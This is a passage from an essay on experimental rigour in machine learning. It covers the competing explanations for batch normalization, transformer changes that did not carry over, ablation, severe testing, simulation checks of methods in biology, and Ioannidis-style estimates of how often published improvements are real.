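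*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) tested whether batch normalization helps by stabilizing the inputs to each layer. The researchers added random noise after each batch normalization layer and changed the noise's mean and spread at every training step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalization. If stability were the reason batch normalization helps, most of the benefit should have disappeared. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without.

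They also tried a broader definition of the shift. For each layer, they measured how much the direction of its training update changed once the earlier layers had been updated. On this measure, networks with batch normalization often had as much shift as networks without it, or more.

This is good evidence against the original explanation, at least for the networks tested, which were mainly one image classifier on CIFAR-10 and some simplified linear networks. It is not evidence that batch normalization doesn't help. It also leaves open whether unstable inputs are harmful. The same amount of noise stopped the ordinary network from training at all, so batch normalization may help a network tolerate unstable inputs rather than prevent them. A defender of the original explanation could add that each normalization step partly removes the noise added after the previous one.

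Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different reason why batch normalization helps. Each training step moves the parameters in a direction in which a small change would reduce the error. They found that with batch normalization the error changes more smoothly as the parameters move, so the direction remains reliable over a longer step and researchers can use higher learning rates. They also proved that adding batch normalization makes the error smoother under certain conditions. Networks with three other kinds of normalization, which do not keep the inputs stable, also had smoother error and trained about as well.

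The new explanation fits more of the evidence, but its proponents tested it less directly than they tested the old one. They showed that smoothness and fast training occur together across several methods. They did not run the equivalent of their noise experiment, which would have kept batch normalization while making the error rough again.

*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the method's benefit to letting training adjust the length and direction of a layer's parameters separately. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) describes an effect that resembles the fox's path. Some networks tend to develop increasingly negative parameters, and subtracting the mean happens to prevent this, although researchers introduced it for another purpose. Several of these explanations may be partly right. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the original one, in which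 later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target".

### Explanation and speculation

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) uses batch normalization as an example of speculation presented as explanation. Later papers repeated as fact the claim that it works by reducing internal covariate shift, although nobody had defined that term precisely enough to say whether the claim was true. Santurkar and colleagues had to supply their own definitions before they could test the claim, and anyone who still favors it can propose another definition. Gould and Lewontin similarly objected to adaptive stories in evolutionary biology because biologists could replace a rejected story with another.

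Lipton and Steinhardt wanted researchers to keep speculating, since intuitions often lead to good methods, but to label speculation as such. They praised the paper on *dropout*, a method that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. The paper compares dropout to sexual reproduction, which breaks up combinations of genes, but does so in a section headed "Motivation", where no reader would mistake the comparison for a finding.

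Ioffe and Szegedy were more careful than their reputation suggests. They also listed other possible benefits and left the exact effect on training to further study. But their paper's title attributes faster training to "Reducing Internal Covariate Shift", and that is the explanation that spread.

An author can also offer no explanation. In 2020 Noam Shazeer tested several replacements for one layer of the *transformer*, the network design behind nearly all language models. They worked well, and Shazeer attributed their success to "divine benevolence". One of them, SwiGLU, later became standard. People have used it successfully without an explanation, but they can't predict when it might stop helping.

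### Changes that did not carry over

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase and compared them with a standard version of 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did were mostly small changes (such as SwiGLU), changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes that their inventors had developed in the same codebase.

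Narang and colleagues considered five explanations and rejected four. Other teams had obtained excellent results with their codebase, so it was not unusual. Their tasks covered the common uses of transformers. They thought a useful change should work without special tuning. They had also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Only six replied, but all six approved it. The remaining explanation was that changes to transformers often do not carry over to other code and tasks.

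The argument about tuning is the weakest of these, because settings chosen for the standard transformer favour it. "Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" did test one case, trying 25 variants of the Universal Transformer, which reuses the same layer many times. Only two did better than the first attempt, and none matched the standard version.

Their list also leaves out the possibility that some of the original gains came from chance or a neglected baseline. "It does not carry over" suggests that the change really helped in its original setting, but some of the changes may never have helped. Their experiment can't show which is true, because it didn't rerun the original comparisons. Either way, nothing in the original papers' explanations pointed to the failures.

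*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu et al., 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes and a 1.2-billion-parameter model. It estimated chance variation from three baseline runs. By that standard, six changes helped, six hurt, and seven made no clear difference. With 19 tests at the 5% level, there is a 62% chance of at least one false positive even if no change has any effect. After the paper corrected for this, only Softpick and HybridNorm still counted as improvements.

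Even those two are uncertain, because three runs give only a rough estimate of chance variation. Allowing for that raises HybridNorm's p-value to about 0.11 before any correction. But the paper's title may be too pessimistic about larger models. The seven promising changes that also completed training at 3 billion parameters all beat the baseline by about a point or more. They shared a single baseline run, though, so an unusually poor baseline run could have made all seven look better than they are.

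At the larger size, HybridNorm's training broke down at nearly the same point with all three seeds. Earlier theory provides a possible reason: HybridNorm normalizes partly after a layer's computation, which is known to become unstable in deeper networks. A good explanation can help people predict such failures, but Zhao and colleagues applied this one afterwards, so they would need another experiment to confirm it, such as moving only that normalization step.

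### What removing a part can show

Researchers usually test whether a component matters by running the system with and without it, as Langley suggested, which is now called *ablation*. If removing the spelling part shrinks the library's lead by more than chance would, that part contributes to the lead in that setting. Many papers don't establish even that much. Ioffe and Szegedy's results work as an ablation. They report 14 times fewer training steps in their abstract, but batch normalization alone cut the number by a factor of only 2.3.

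Ablation can mislead when parts interact. Suppose the library's method also has a part that reads words as short runs of letters, so that "libary" still resembles "library". Either part alone raises accuracy from 79.5% to 81.0%, and so do both together. Removing one at a time then changes nothing, and the researcher wrongly concludes that neither matters. Suppose instead that the parts help only when combined. Removing either one then loses the whole 1.5 points, so adding the two losses gives 3 points, twice the actual gain. Testing all four combinations would reveal both situations, but a method with ten parts has 1,024 combinations.

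In the case of batch normalization, much of the speed-up beyond what the method achieved alone came from a higher learning rate. But without batch normalization, the original network's parameters grew out of control when the learning rate was raised even fivefold, so this further speed-up should be credited to the two changes together.

Removing a part may also make the network smaller, or leave it with a learning rate that suited only the complete version. A fairer test replaces the part with something of the same size and tunes both versions again. Even then, an ablation doesn't show how the part helps. If the spelling part also turns capitals into lower case, removing it removes both effects. To separate them, the researcher has to keep the part and cancel only one of its effects, as Santurkar and colleagues did by adding noise.

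Researchers also use "ablation" for switching off a piece of a finished model without retraining. This is common in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside trained models. It measures how much the finished model depends on the piece but doesn't show whether a model could have learned to do without it.

Sean Trott and a colleague used this method to study how small language models tell apart two meanings of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes how they looked for *attention heads* (parts of a transformer that draw information from other words) that linked "lamb" to the word before it. They switched these heads off at many points during training and compared the damage with that from switching off random heads. This comparison serves as a null model, since removing almost any part may do some harm. The chosen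 heads mattered more than random ones, but only after the model had learned the distinction.

The effect was weaker in larger models, where other heads could do the same job. Trott also warns against calling the heads studied "disambiguation heads", because further tests suggested that in the smallest models they did something simpler, such as attending to the previous word.

An untrained network is another null model. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which popular interpretability tools gave plausible-looking results on networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing. A researcher who finds a meaningful-looking pattern in a trained network should therefore check whether the same tool finds one in the network before training.

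### Understanding a model through its training

Saphra thinks that ablating finished models is not enough. Her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) criticizes researchers who explain a trained model without looking at how it developed. A structure may be *vestigial*, like the human tailbone, which means it was useful early in training but no longer is. Switching it off may still do damage because other parts of the network developed around it, so ablation can make it look useful. Conversely, a structure that the finished model doesn't need may have been necessary earlier in training, as webbed limbs for gliding may come before wings.

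The main example in *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, is the *selective neuron*, a neuron in an image classifier that responds strongly to a single class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, accuracy improved, even though the classifier would seem to need them to recognize cats. Biderman and colleagues report that a later study traced these neurons to an early stage of training.

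Saphra's own research shows what the approach can add. Some attention heads in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, link words by their grammatical roles, such as a verb and its object. One team had noticed these heads, and another had found that removing them did more damage than removing others. Saphra and her colleagues then collected three more kinds of evidence:

1. They compared 25 versions of BERT trained with different seeds. Versions with more of this structure were not clearly better at grammar.
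2. They followed the training of new versions. The structure appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and scores on grammar tests jumped soon afterwards.
3. They changed the training. Encouraging the structure made both it and the grammatical ability appear earlier. Suppressing it left the model persistently poor at grammar.

The third result is by far the strongest, because two things can appear one after the other without either causing the other. However, penalizing grammatical attention may also interfere with attention in general. This objection applies less to encouraging the structure, because doing so made the ability appear earlier. But it did not make the finished model better overall, so the structure seems to matter more for when the model learns grammar than for how well it eventually fills in missing words.

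Saphra accepts that observing training can't settle questions of cause, writing, "Causal claims require interventions!" She also accepts that some simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, can be made without studying the model's training history. She proposes only that researchers repeat their analysis on several copies of the model saved at different stages of training, which takes little extra work when such copies exist. Companies rarely release these copies for their largest models, and even more rarely release several complete training runs.

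Saphra also co-wrote a position paper with Biderman and colleagues that extends the argument to the whole field. They want researchers to explain why training produces a behaviour instead of patching the finished model. They propose judging progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, change course during training, and finally design training that produces the property reliably. They admit that someone could do all this without understanding anything, for instance by fitting a curve to past runs, which is how researchers already predict a language model's average error from its size and computing budget.

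Researchers predicted that language models would better memorize text that appeared later in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with refined methods confirmed the prediction. Biderman and colleagues present this as good science, and it may be, since the prediction came first and several teams found the effect. But a researcher attached to a false idea would also refine the method after a disappointing result. It would help to know whether the refined method could also have found no effect.

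Many engineers would reply that the field has improved enormously without such theories. Biderman and colleagues agree, but argue that unexplained successes are fragile and offer little guidance for larger models. HybridNorm's failure at 3 billion parameters supports their argument. SwiGLU has lasted for years without an agreed explanation, which supports the engineers' view. A fair comparison is usually enough for someone who only needs a better classifier this month. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that most interpretability research still treats trained models as static.

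### Where the analogy with evolution breaks

Training differs from natural selection, which works on a population of organisms that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Training usually adjusts a single model, step by step, in a direction calculated to reduce its errors. This is closer to one animal growing than to a species evolving, and Trott compares it to child development. Terms such as "vestigial" are still useful because they suggest hypotheses to test, but a biological parallel is not evidence that a structure in a network is vestigial.

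Machine learning algorithms resemble an evolving population in some ways. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, point out that algorithms vary, that new papers inherit features from old ones, and that some features die out. They suggest that batch normalization and similar inventions succeeded partly because they let researchers change one part of a system without readjusting the rest. That would explain why batch normalization became popular, but not why it speeds up training.

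They also acknowledge where this comparison is strained. New research ideas do not seem random in the way that mutations are. It isn't clear whether papers, programs or scientists are being selected, and their account has no numbers.

The lack of numbers matters most for the null model. Kimura could calculate how fast useless mutations should spread, because biologists can estimate mutation rates and population sizes. Nobody has a similar formula for useless components in machine learning. They probably spread too, since researchers copy successful programs whole, including any parts that do nothing. A component's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it helps, but nobody can calculate how weak.

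Another difference is that organisms have no designer, whereas Ioffe and Szegedy wrote down what batch normalization was for. Their stated purpose explains why they built it, but not why it works.

Machine learning researchers can retrain a small network, sometimes in an afternoon, with a component removed or with the problem it supposedly fixes reintroduced. They therefore have less excuse than biologists for leaving a plausible explanation untested.

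## Designing a test that a false claim would fail

The library's researcher may believe that the new method wins because it corrects spelling, but an experiment can support that belief only if the result could have gone against it. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on this idea. A claim passes a *severe test* if it survives a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. Mayo (2025) applied the idea to machine learning in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, a talk at a conference on AI ethics. In her account, data that fit a claim are not evidence for it if nobody has tried hard to find out whether it is wrong.

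### Severity, p-values and surprise

A small p-value doesn't make a test severe. Suppose the library's researcher uses 10,000 questions and 20 runs of each method, and the new method still leads by 1.5 points. The standard error is 0.41, so the p-value is about 0.0003. But if the researcher tried 20 settings of the new method and only one of the baseline, the new method would lead by at least 1.5 points about half the time even if the two algorithms were equally good. Its lead would be statistically significant about three-quarters of the time. Mayo calls such a p-value *nominal*, because the researcher calculated it as if there had been one planned comparison.

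Stopping an experiment as soon as the result is significant also makes the reported p-value too low. A table in Mayo's talk shows the probability that this procedure will have produced a significant result by a given point when there is no effect. That probability rises as the experiment continues, and it reaches 1 if the researcher never gives up.

Readers of published papers need to know how often a procedure leads to false claims, and the stopping plan affects that. Many Bayesian statisticians still think the stopping plan is irrelevant, because in their view the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis. Two researchers with the same 50 results would then have the same evidence, even if one of them would have continued until the result was significant. It does seem odd that someone's private plans should affect what 50 results mean.

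A test can provide good evidence without making a new or surprising prediction. Police who search a DNA database for a match to a crime scene choose their suspect by looking at the data, yet Mayo counts the match as good evidence because the method rarely picks the wrong person. If an innocent person's profile has a one in a billion chance of matching, a search of a million innocent people has only a 0.1% chance of producing a match. Researchers also tested thalidomide on different animal species until they found a breed of rabbit in which it caused the birth defects already seen in babies. They already knew that the effect was real, so they didn't risk inferring a false effect by searching until they found it.

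Conversely, a successful prediction about new data can be a weak test. The library's researcher might correctly predict that the new model will win on next month's questions. This is a good test of the claim about the two models, but it hardly tests the claim about the algorithms, because a lead caused by unequal tuning would also last into next month.

Explanations of a computer's decisions need the same scrutiny. Mayo cites work by Zhou and Joachims on companies that must justify such decisions, for example labelling someone a high risk for a loan. A company that searches through enough personal characteristics can find a respectable one that correlates with the decision, even if the real reason was race or chance. The correlation is real, but it doesn't support the company's explanation, because the search would have found one even if the explanation were false.

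The philosopher Ben Jantzen, who commented on the talk, suggested that leaderboards also fail the severity requirement, because contestants can adjust their models to the public scores. Mayo replied that contests have safeguards, such as hidden test data and limits on submissions, and she doubts that climbing a leaderboard is like hunting for small p-values. The Kaggle results support Mayo's view. Jantzen also worried that benchmark data may not represent the systems on which people will use the models. This objection is harder to answer, and hiding part of the test set does not make the data more representative.

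### Drummond against the standard comparison

In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* (2006), Drummond criticized each part of the field's usual experiment as weak. Researchers ran two algorithms on some well-known datasets, tested the differences for significance, and declared the algorithm with more significant wins the better one.

A single score leaves out much of what people care about, such as which mistakes do serious harm or whether anyone can understand the model. The datasets are not random samples of anything. One collection of DNA sequences, for example, had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, whereas the ratio in real DNA is more like 1 to 20. The significance test can only reject the hypothesis that two algorithms are exactly equal, and they almost never are. With about 820,000 questions, the library would usually find a significant difference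 even if the new model's true lead were a tenth of a point.

In Mayo's terms, rejecting exact equality severely tests the claim that some difference exists, but not the claim that the difference is useful or that the researchers have explained it. Drummond recommended confidence intervals, which at least show the size of the difference, and more open-ended exploration of when and why algorithms work. He worried that reviewers accepted papers with tiny significant gains and rejected papers with interesting ideas.

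Mayo and Drummond disagree more about significance tests than about evidence. Mayo defends the tests and blames selective reporting, while Drummond would give them a much smaller role. But reducing the role of tests doesn't remove the selection problem. If researchers tuned only their own method, a confidence interval for the difference between it and a competing method will be centred on the wrong number.

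### Races and experiments

Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, criticized most experiments on search algorithms for resembling track meets. Such *competitive testing* shows which algorithm is faster but not why. Hooker proposed replacing it with *scientific testing*, in which researchers change one feature of an algorithm or problem and hold the others fixed to find out whether that feature causes the difference.

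Hooker's main example is a logic puzzle. The task is to decide whether each variable in a set of formulas, such as "x or y" and "x or not y", can be made true or false so that all the formulas hold. A common algorithm picks a variable, tries one value, simplifies the remaining formulas, and goes back to try the other value if it reaches a contradiction. Its *branching rule* decides which variable to pick and which value to try first. Some rules work much better than others.

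Hooker and a colleague considered two explanations for why some branching rules work well. Good rules might choose the branch most likely to contain a solution, or the one that most simplifies the remaining formulas. The researchers built a mathematical model of each explanation, predicted which rules would do best, and tested the rules in otherwise identical programs. The results contradicted the first explanation and agreed with the second.

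Hooker recommends counting the steps in a search, rather than timing the program, when the explanations being tested concern the number of steps, as these did. The study's programs were deliberately plain and slower than some in the literature, so the study contributed nothing by the usual standard of speed.

Hooker also thought that benchmarks and algorithms shape each other in a kind of evolution. A problem tends to enter a benchmark because somebody published an algorithm that solves it well. Researchers then judge later algorithms on that problem, so an algorithm with different strengths looks like a failure and its inventor may never publish it. Hooker proposed instead to generate artificial problems that differ in chosen respects, such as size and structure, and to test every combination. Benchmarks would remain useful for judging finished products.

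This advice was easier to follow when one person could run the experiments overnight on a workstation. Testing four features at three levels each takes 81 combinations, and training a large language model 81 times to study one component is impractical. But many of the interesting features belong to the test questions, which researchers can change without retraining the model. Hooker was too optimistic in calling fair tuning a "nonproblem" for controlled experiments, because researchers still have to choose which settings to try.

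### Three explanations for the library's lead

The biophysicist John Platt gave the best-known recipe for such experiments. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, argued that molecular biology and particle physics were advancing so quickly because their researchers systematically followed these steps:

1. Think of several explanations.
2. Design an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one of them.
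3. Carry it out carefully enough to get a clear result.
4. Divide the surviving explanation into more specific ones and start again.

For example, when a cell divides, the two strands of its DNA might stay together or separate. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl labelled the strands by weight and found that they separate. Platt took the idea of considering several explanations from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who thought that researchers with only one explanation become attached to it as parents do to a child. Platt also recommended asking what experiment could disprove a theory, and what theory an experiment disproves.

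Platt's historical evidence is less convincing than the method he recommends. He picked two successful fields and credited their success to that method, but their problems may have been easier to solve. He mentioned this explanation and called it inadequate without testing it.

The library's lead of 1.5 points has at least three possible explanations. The spelling part may help by correcting misspelled words, it may help by turning capitals into lower case, or the lead may come from tuning the new method more than the baseline. Suppose one ordinary question in ten contains a misspelling and another one in ten is in capitals. If either of the first two explanations accounts for the whole lead, the lead on the affected questions must be about 15 points to produce 1.5 points overall.

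The researcher collects 1,000 new questions, all correctly spelled and in lower case, and makes two altered copies of each. One copy has a typing error in an important word, and the other is in capitals. The researcher then tests the original models on all three sets, and repeats the test with a baseline that has had the same 20 tries at tuning as the new method. The explanations predict different leads, in percentage points:

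| Explanation | Plain questions | Misspelled | In capitals | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling | 0 | 15 | 0 | Little change |
| Lowers capitals | 0 | 0 | 15 | Little change |
| Unequal tuning | About 1.5 | About 1.5 | About 1.5 | About 0 throughout |

This experiment also needs fewer questions than the original comparison. Suppose that on 20% of the misspelled questions only the new model is right, and on 5% only the baseline is right. By Miller's formula, about 80 misspelled questions are enough to detect the difference with 80% power. Detecting the 1.5-point lead on ordinary questions takes about 3,650.

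If the new method leads by 15 points on the misspelled questions and has no lead on the others, the spelling explanation has passed a severe test, because that pattern would be very unlikely under either rival explanation. The result could also be mixed, with a lead of 7 or 8 points on both altered sets, because several causes can contribute to a better score. Platt's recipe suits explanations that exclude one another, like the two for DNA. With a mixed result, the experiment would instead show how much each cause contributes, though it still couldn't rule out an explanation that nobody had thought of.

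The researcher could easily spoil this experiment by taking the typing errors from the same list that the spelling part uses to correct them. The new method would then do well on the misspelled set even if it handled real people's mistakes badly.

### Testing the tests on simulated data

Evolutionary biologists have made this kind of mistake with their own statistical methods. They can rarely check a method's conclusions against the truth, because nobody observed the species evolving. So they simulate evolution, run the method on the resulting data, and see whether it recovers the simulated history. Felsenstein's 40 simulated species were a test of this kind. *Simulation Tests of Methods in Evolution, Ecology, and Systematics* (Lotterhos, Fitzpatrick and Blackmon, 2022) reviewed how well biologists carry out these tests.

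They describe a pattern of methods "developed first, broken later". One example is FDIST, a program that searches for genes under natural selection by looking for unusually large differences between populations. Biologists used it widely for about 15 years. Between 2010 and 2014, four studies tested FDIST and its extensions on simulated populations with more realistic histories and found that these methods often flagged genes that selection had not affected. In one of the studies, the researchers kept the average genetic difference between populations the same but varied the populations' history, which changed how much the genes differed by chance. Citations of FDIST began to fall only after 2015. Citations only roughly measure how much a method is used, and newer methods would have drawn some users away in any case.

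Developers make several common mistakes that are familiar from machine learning. They tune their own method but leave the others on default settings, choose the metric after seeing the results, or simulate data that satisfy their method's assumptions. Lotterhos and colleagues point out that testing on such simulated data only *verifies* that the program carries out its equations correctly. To *evaluate* a method, researchers must also test it on data that break its assumptions. To *validate* it for a particular use, they must decide beforehand how accurate it needs to be, then test it on real data they have held back.

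Even when the truth is known, the choice of metric can determine which method scores higher. In one example, ten genes out of 100 are under selection. Method A puts five of them among its top six candidates but scatters the rest. Method B finds eight in its top 20, but only one in its top five. A common metric that emphasizes the top of the list scores A higher, by 0.37 to 0.29, while another common metric scores B higher, by 0.82 to 0.63. A biologist who can test only six genes should choose A.

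Biologists have also tested methods on meaningless data to see whether the methods would still find a pattern. Lotterhos and colleagues report that one team laid classical paintings over a map of Europe and used their colours to predict where species live. The paintings sometimes predicted this better than real environmental data did. In another test, the number of letters in a species' name appeared to predict how fast new species form. A method that finds such effects would probably also have found an effect of climate or diet, whether or not one existed.

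### A protocol for learning algorithms

A matching protocol for machine learning would test the whole procedure by which researchers decide that one algorithm is better, including the tuning. For the library's researcher, it might go like this:

1. Before any runs, write down where the new method should help, where it should make no difference, and the smallest lead that would be worth having.
2. Ask someone who didn't invent the method to make the test data. Some sets should suit the new method, some should suit its rivals, and some should be real questions with a planted difficulty, such as misspellings copied from another library's records.
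3. Include cases where the right verdict is "no difference". Enter the baseline twice under different names, and add to it a useless part of the same size as the spelling part.
4. Include cases with a known improvement, for example by giving one copy of the baseline many more training questions.
5. Give the methods code names, and have people who know neither which method is new nor how the data were made tune each one equally.
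6. Count how often the procedure declares a winner in each case, and report how much the scores vary between runs as well as the standard error.
7. Test the methods once on untouched real questions, against the standard set in the first step.

The third step would have exposed the unfair comparison at the start of this section. If the researcher compared the baseline with itself 100 times, trying 20 settings for one copy and one for the other, they would find a significant improvement for the favoured copy about 75 times. With a sound procedure, they would find one two or three times. Reimers and Gurevych ran a similar check by comparing models that differed only in the seed.

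Blinding would be the hardest step, because an experienced researcher can often recognize a method from its code. Lotterhos and colleagues examined 37 evaluations of methods in biology. Of these, 34 compared several methods and 24 shared their data or code, but none reported two-way blinding, in which the people who tune the methods don't know the true answers and the people who simulate the data don't know the methods.

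A more basic limit of simulated data is that real data may differ from them in ways nobody thought to include. Lotterhos and colleagues mention a machine learning program that classified regions of the genome well when its makers tested it on simulated populations of constant size, but much worse when the populations had shrunk and mixed, as real ones do. Simulations are therefore better at showing that a procedure fails than that it will work.

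### Whether the biologists meet their own standard

Ecology and evolutionary biology have reliability problems too. In *Same data, different analysts* (2025), many analysts estimated different effects from the same ecological and evolutionary data. Because everyone had the same sample, the disagreement must come from the analysts' choices, as the shifting ranks did in Nießl and colleagues' 288 analyses. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* describes the same kind of exercise in social science, but it found only three papers, covering five hypotheses, whose results it could compare.

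*Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M)* (Yang, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, 2023) connects low power with exaggerated effects. A significant result that gets the size of an effect wrong is a *Type M error*, and one that gets the direction wrong is a *Type S error*. Low power leads to both, as the library's example shows. Suppose the researcher tests the new model on 1,000 questions. If the model is really 1.5 points better, the significant results will overstate its lead by about 75% on average. If it is really only 0.3 points better, they will overstate the lead about eightfold, and roughly one in five of them will favour the baseline. When journals publish mainly significant results, people read these exaggerated or reversed results.

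*Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* checked meta-analyses (analyses that combine the results of many studies) on the sexual signals of animals. The researchers extracted the original data again and looked for studies that the meta-analyses had missed. They found errors and omissions, but these were mostly small and rarely changed the conclusion. This shows that the meta-analyses summarized the literature fairly accurately, but if the published results are exaggerated, their average will be too.

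None of this makes the biologists' standards wrong. Some biologists found that FDIST was unreliable by applying those standards to it. But the record shows that a field can have good methods for decades without most of its researchers using them, so machine learning would gain little by adopting the protocol only on paper.

### Success as a kind of rigour

Some researchers would say that machine learning already has a demanding standard, which is whether the system works. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) distinguishes conceptual rigour (clear definitions), epistemic rigour (well-founded knowledge) and operational rigour (reliable performance in practice). Aircraft engineers get reliable performance partly from theory, but in modern AI, according to Nguyen, operational rigour takes the place of theory. AI researchers can measure a system, adjust it to improve the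 result and repeat this very quickly, which doctors and bridge builders can't do.

This is a fair defence of much engineering, and it is compatible with requiring severe tests. If the library uses the new method for a year and staff record every question that reaches the wrong department, they will find out if the method is bad. The year's use is therefore a severe test of the claim that the method works at that library. It is a poor test of any explanation for why the method works, and it doesn't show that the new method is better than the baseline unless the library runs both over the same period.

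Nguyen doesn't think operational success is enough for every purpose. Image classifiers have recognized cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, so a high score can come from the wrong cue. Nguyen also thinks the priority reverses for *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Alignment researchers need to know what a powerful system won't do in situations they haven't tested, and good scores in tested situations can't establish that.

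Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* that the field should give less weight to both benchmark scores and theorems. He proposes, much as Hooker did in 1995, that researchers start with an idea about how learning systems work, derive a *signature* (a pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right), and design an experiment to look for it. The experiment should include *negative controls*, which are cases where the pattern should be absent. Such experiments can be small, so researchers without large budgets could run them.

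Diaz-Rodriguez considers the objection that researchers may unconsciously design these experiments to confirm a favourite story, whereas a benchmark is harder to manipulate. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that explicit signatures and negative controls can make a tailored experiment just as rigorous. Whether they do depends on the signature, as the position paper's own hypothetical example shows. Its hypothesis is that attention makes language models stick more closely to a topic as the prompt gets longer. The signature is that the text they write becomes more similar to the prompt, and the negative control is an older kind of network without attention.

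The idea could fail this test, since a flat or falling trend would count against it. But a longer prompt gives any model that writes competently more information about the topic, whether or not it uses attention. The older network might fail to show the trend simply because it writes badly. A more severe test would compare models that write equally well and differ only in whether they use attention.

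## How far to believe a published improvement

Most people who read about a new method won't test it themselves. They know it beat a baseline in somebody else's experiment and have to decide how far to believe the improvement. That depends on the experiment, but also on how often methods of this kind turn out to work.

### From a win to a probability

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) calculates the chance that a positive result in medical research is true. This depends on the share of tested ideas that are true (the *prior*), the power of the experiments, and the chance that an experiment gives a significant result for a false idea (the *false positive rate*).

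Suppose researchers test 1,000 new methods, and 100 of them really improve on their baselines. If the power is 50%, 50 of those 100 win. If the false positive rate is 5%, 45 of the other 900 win too. Readers see 95 wins, and any one of them has a 53% chance of being real. But if researchers tune their own methods harder than the baselines and report whichever metric looks best, the false positive rate might rise to 30%. Then 270 of the 900 win, and the chance that a win is real falls to 50 in 320, or about 16%.

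Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, a response to Ioannidis, put the same calculation more simply, in terms of odds:

odds after a win = odds before × power / false positive rate

A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. A fair experiment with 50% power multiplies the odds by 10, while the tilted one multiplies them by only 1.7. With other priors, the results are:

| Prior | After a win, false positive rate 5% | After a win, false positive rate 30% |
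|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 53% | 16% |
| 30% | 81% | 42% |
| 50% | 91% | 63% |

These figures are rough. Flexible choices also help real improvements reach significance, so Ioannidis assumes that bias turns the same share of failures into wins whether or not the idea is true. That raises the 16% to about 19%. An ordinary test at the 5% level also favours a useless new method only 2.5% of the time, because half of its false alarms favour the baseline. Counting only wins for the new method would raise the 53% to 69%.

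Many machine learning papers report a higher score without any significance test. A new method that is only as good as the one it is compared with still has a 50% chance of scoring higher. In the library's case, with one run of each algorithm, a method that is really 1.5 points better would score higher about 84% of the time. A higher score alone therefore multiplies the odds that the method is really better by 1.7, which raises a prior probability of 10% to about 16%, even if the comparison was perfectly fair.

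If ten teams separately test the same idea and readers hear only that at least one succeeded, the 53% drops to 22%, because a useless idea has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. Ioannidis concluded that findings are less reliable in popular fields. He also expected more false findings where methods of analysis are still experimental and "only 'best' results are reported", with artificial intelligence as his example.

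### Objections to the calculation

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that many published claims are false but found "a degree of circularity" in Ioannidis's proof that most are. They argued that his model weakens the evidence from every study so much that none could be convincing. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the findings in his own examples had chances of being true that ranged from 0.1% to 85%.

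Bias limits how far any experiment can raise the probability that an improvement is real. In the example above, bias would have to turn about 26% of failures into wins to produce a false positive rate of 30%. At that level, even an experiment with perfect power and no chance errors could raise a prior of 10% to only 30%. This limit is too pessimistic for large improvements, because in the model, bias is equally likely to produce a win of any size, while unequal tuning can rarely produce a large one.

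Another objection is that methods don't divide neatly into improvements and non-improvements, since almost every change has some effect, usually a small one. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, repeated the calculation with effects of every size, counting an effect as true only if it was large enough to matter. The chance that a positive result was true stayed about the same or fell slightly. For a good clinical trial with even prior odds, it fell from 85% to 76% when most effects were close to zero, because many effects just below the useful size reached significance.

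Replication helps a great deal if it is fair. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) argued this in response to Ioannidis, in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. They cite a survey of links between genes and common diseases in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently. In the library's terms, a win from a tilted experiment has a 16% chance of being real. A fair replication with 50% power raises that chance to 65% if it succeeds and lowers it to 9% if it fails. If the second team tilts the comparison in the same way, a success raises the chance only from 16% to 24%.

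### The winner's curse

Even when an improvement is real, its published size is probably too large, because significant results tend to exaggerate (the Type M errors described earlier). Statisticians also call this the *winner's curse*. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that it gets worse as power falls. Their formula gives these averages for significant results:

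| True improvement | Power | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard error | 8% | 4.8 times |
| One standard error | 17% | 2.5 times |
| Two standard errors | About 50% | 1.4 times |
| 2.8 standard errors | 80% | 1.1 times |

With one run of each of the library's two algorithms, the standard error of the difference between them is about 1.5 points. If the new algorithm is really 1.5 points better and only significant results are published, the average published lead will be about 3.7 points. At this level of power, the 95% confidence interval around a significant result contains the true value only 84% of the time.

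Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the power of comparisons on GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks. They compared the smallest improvement that each test could detect with 80% power to the average improvement that papers claimed:
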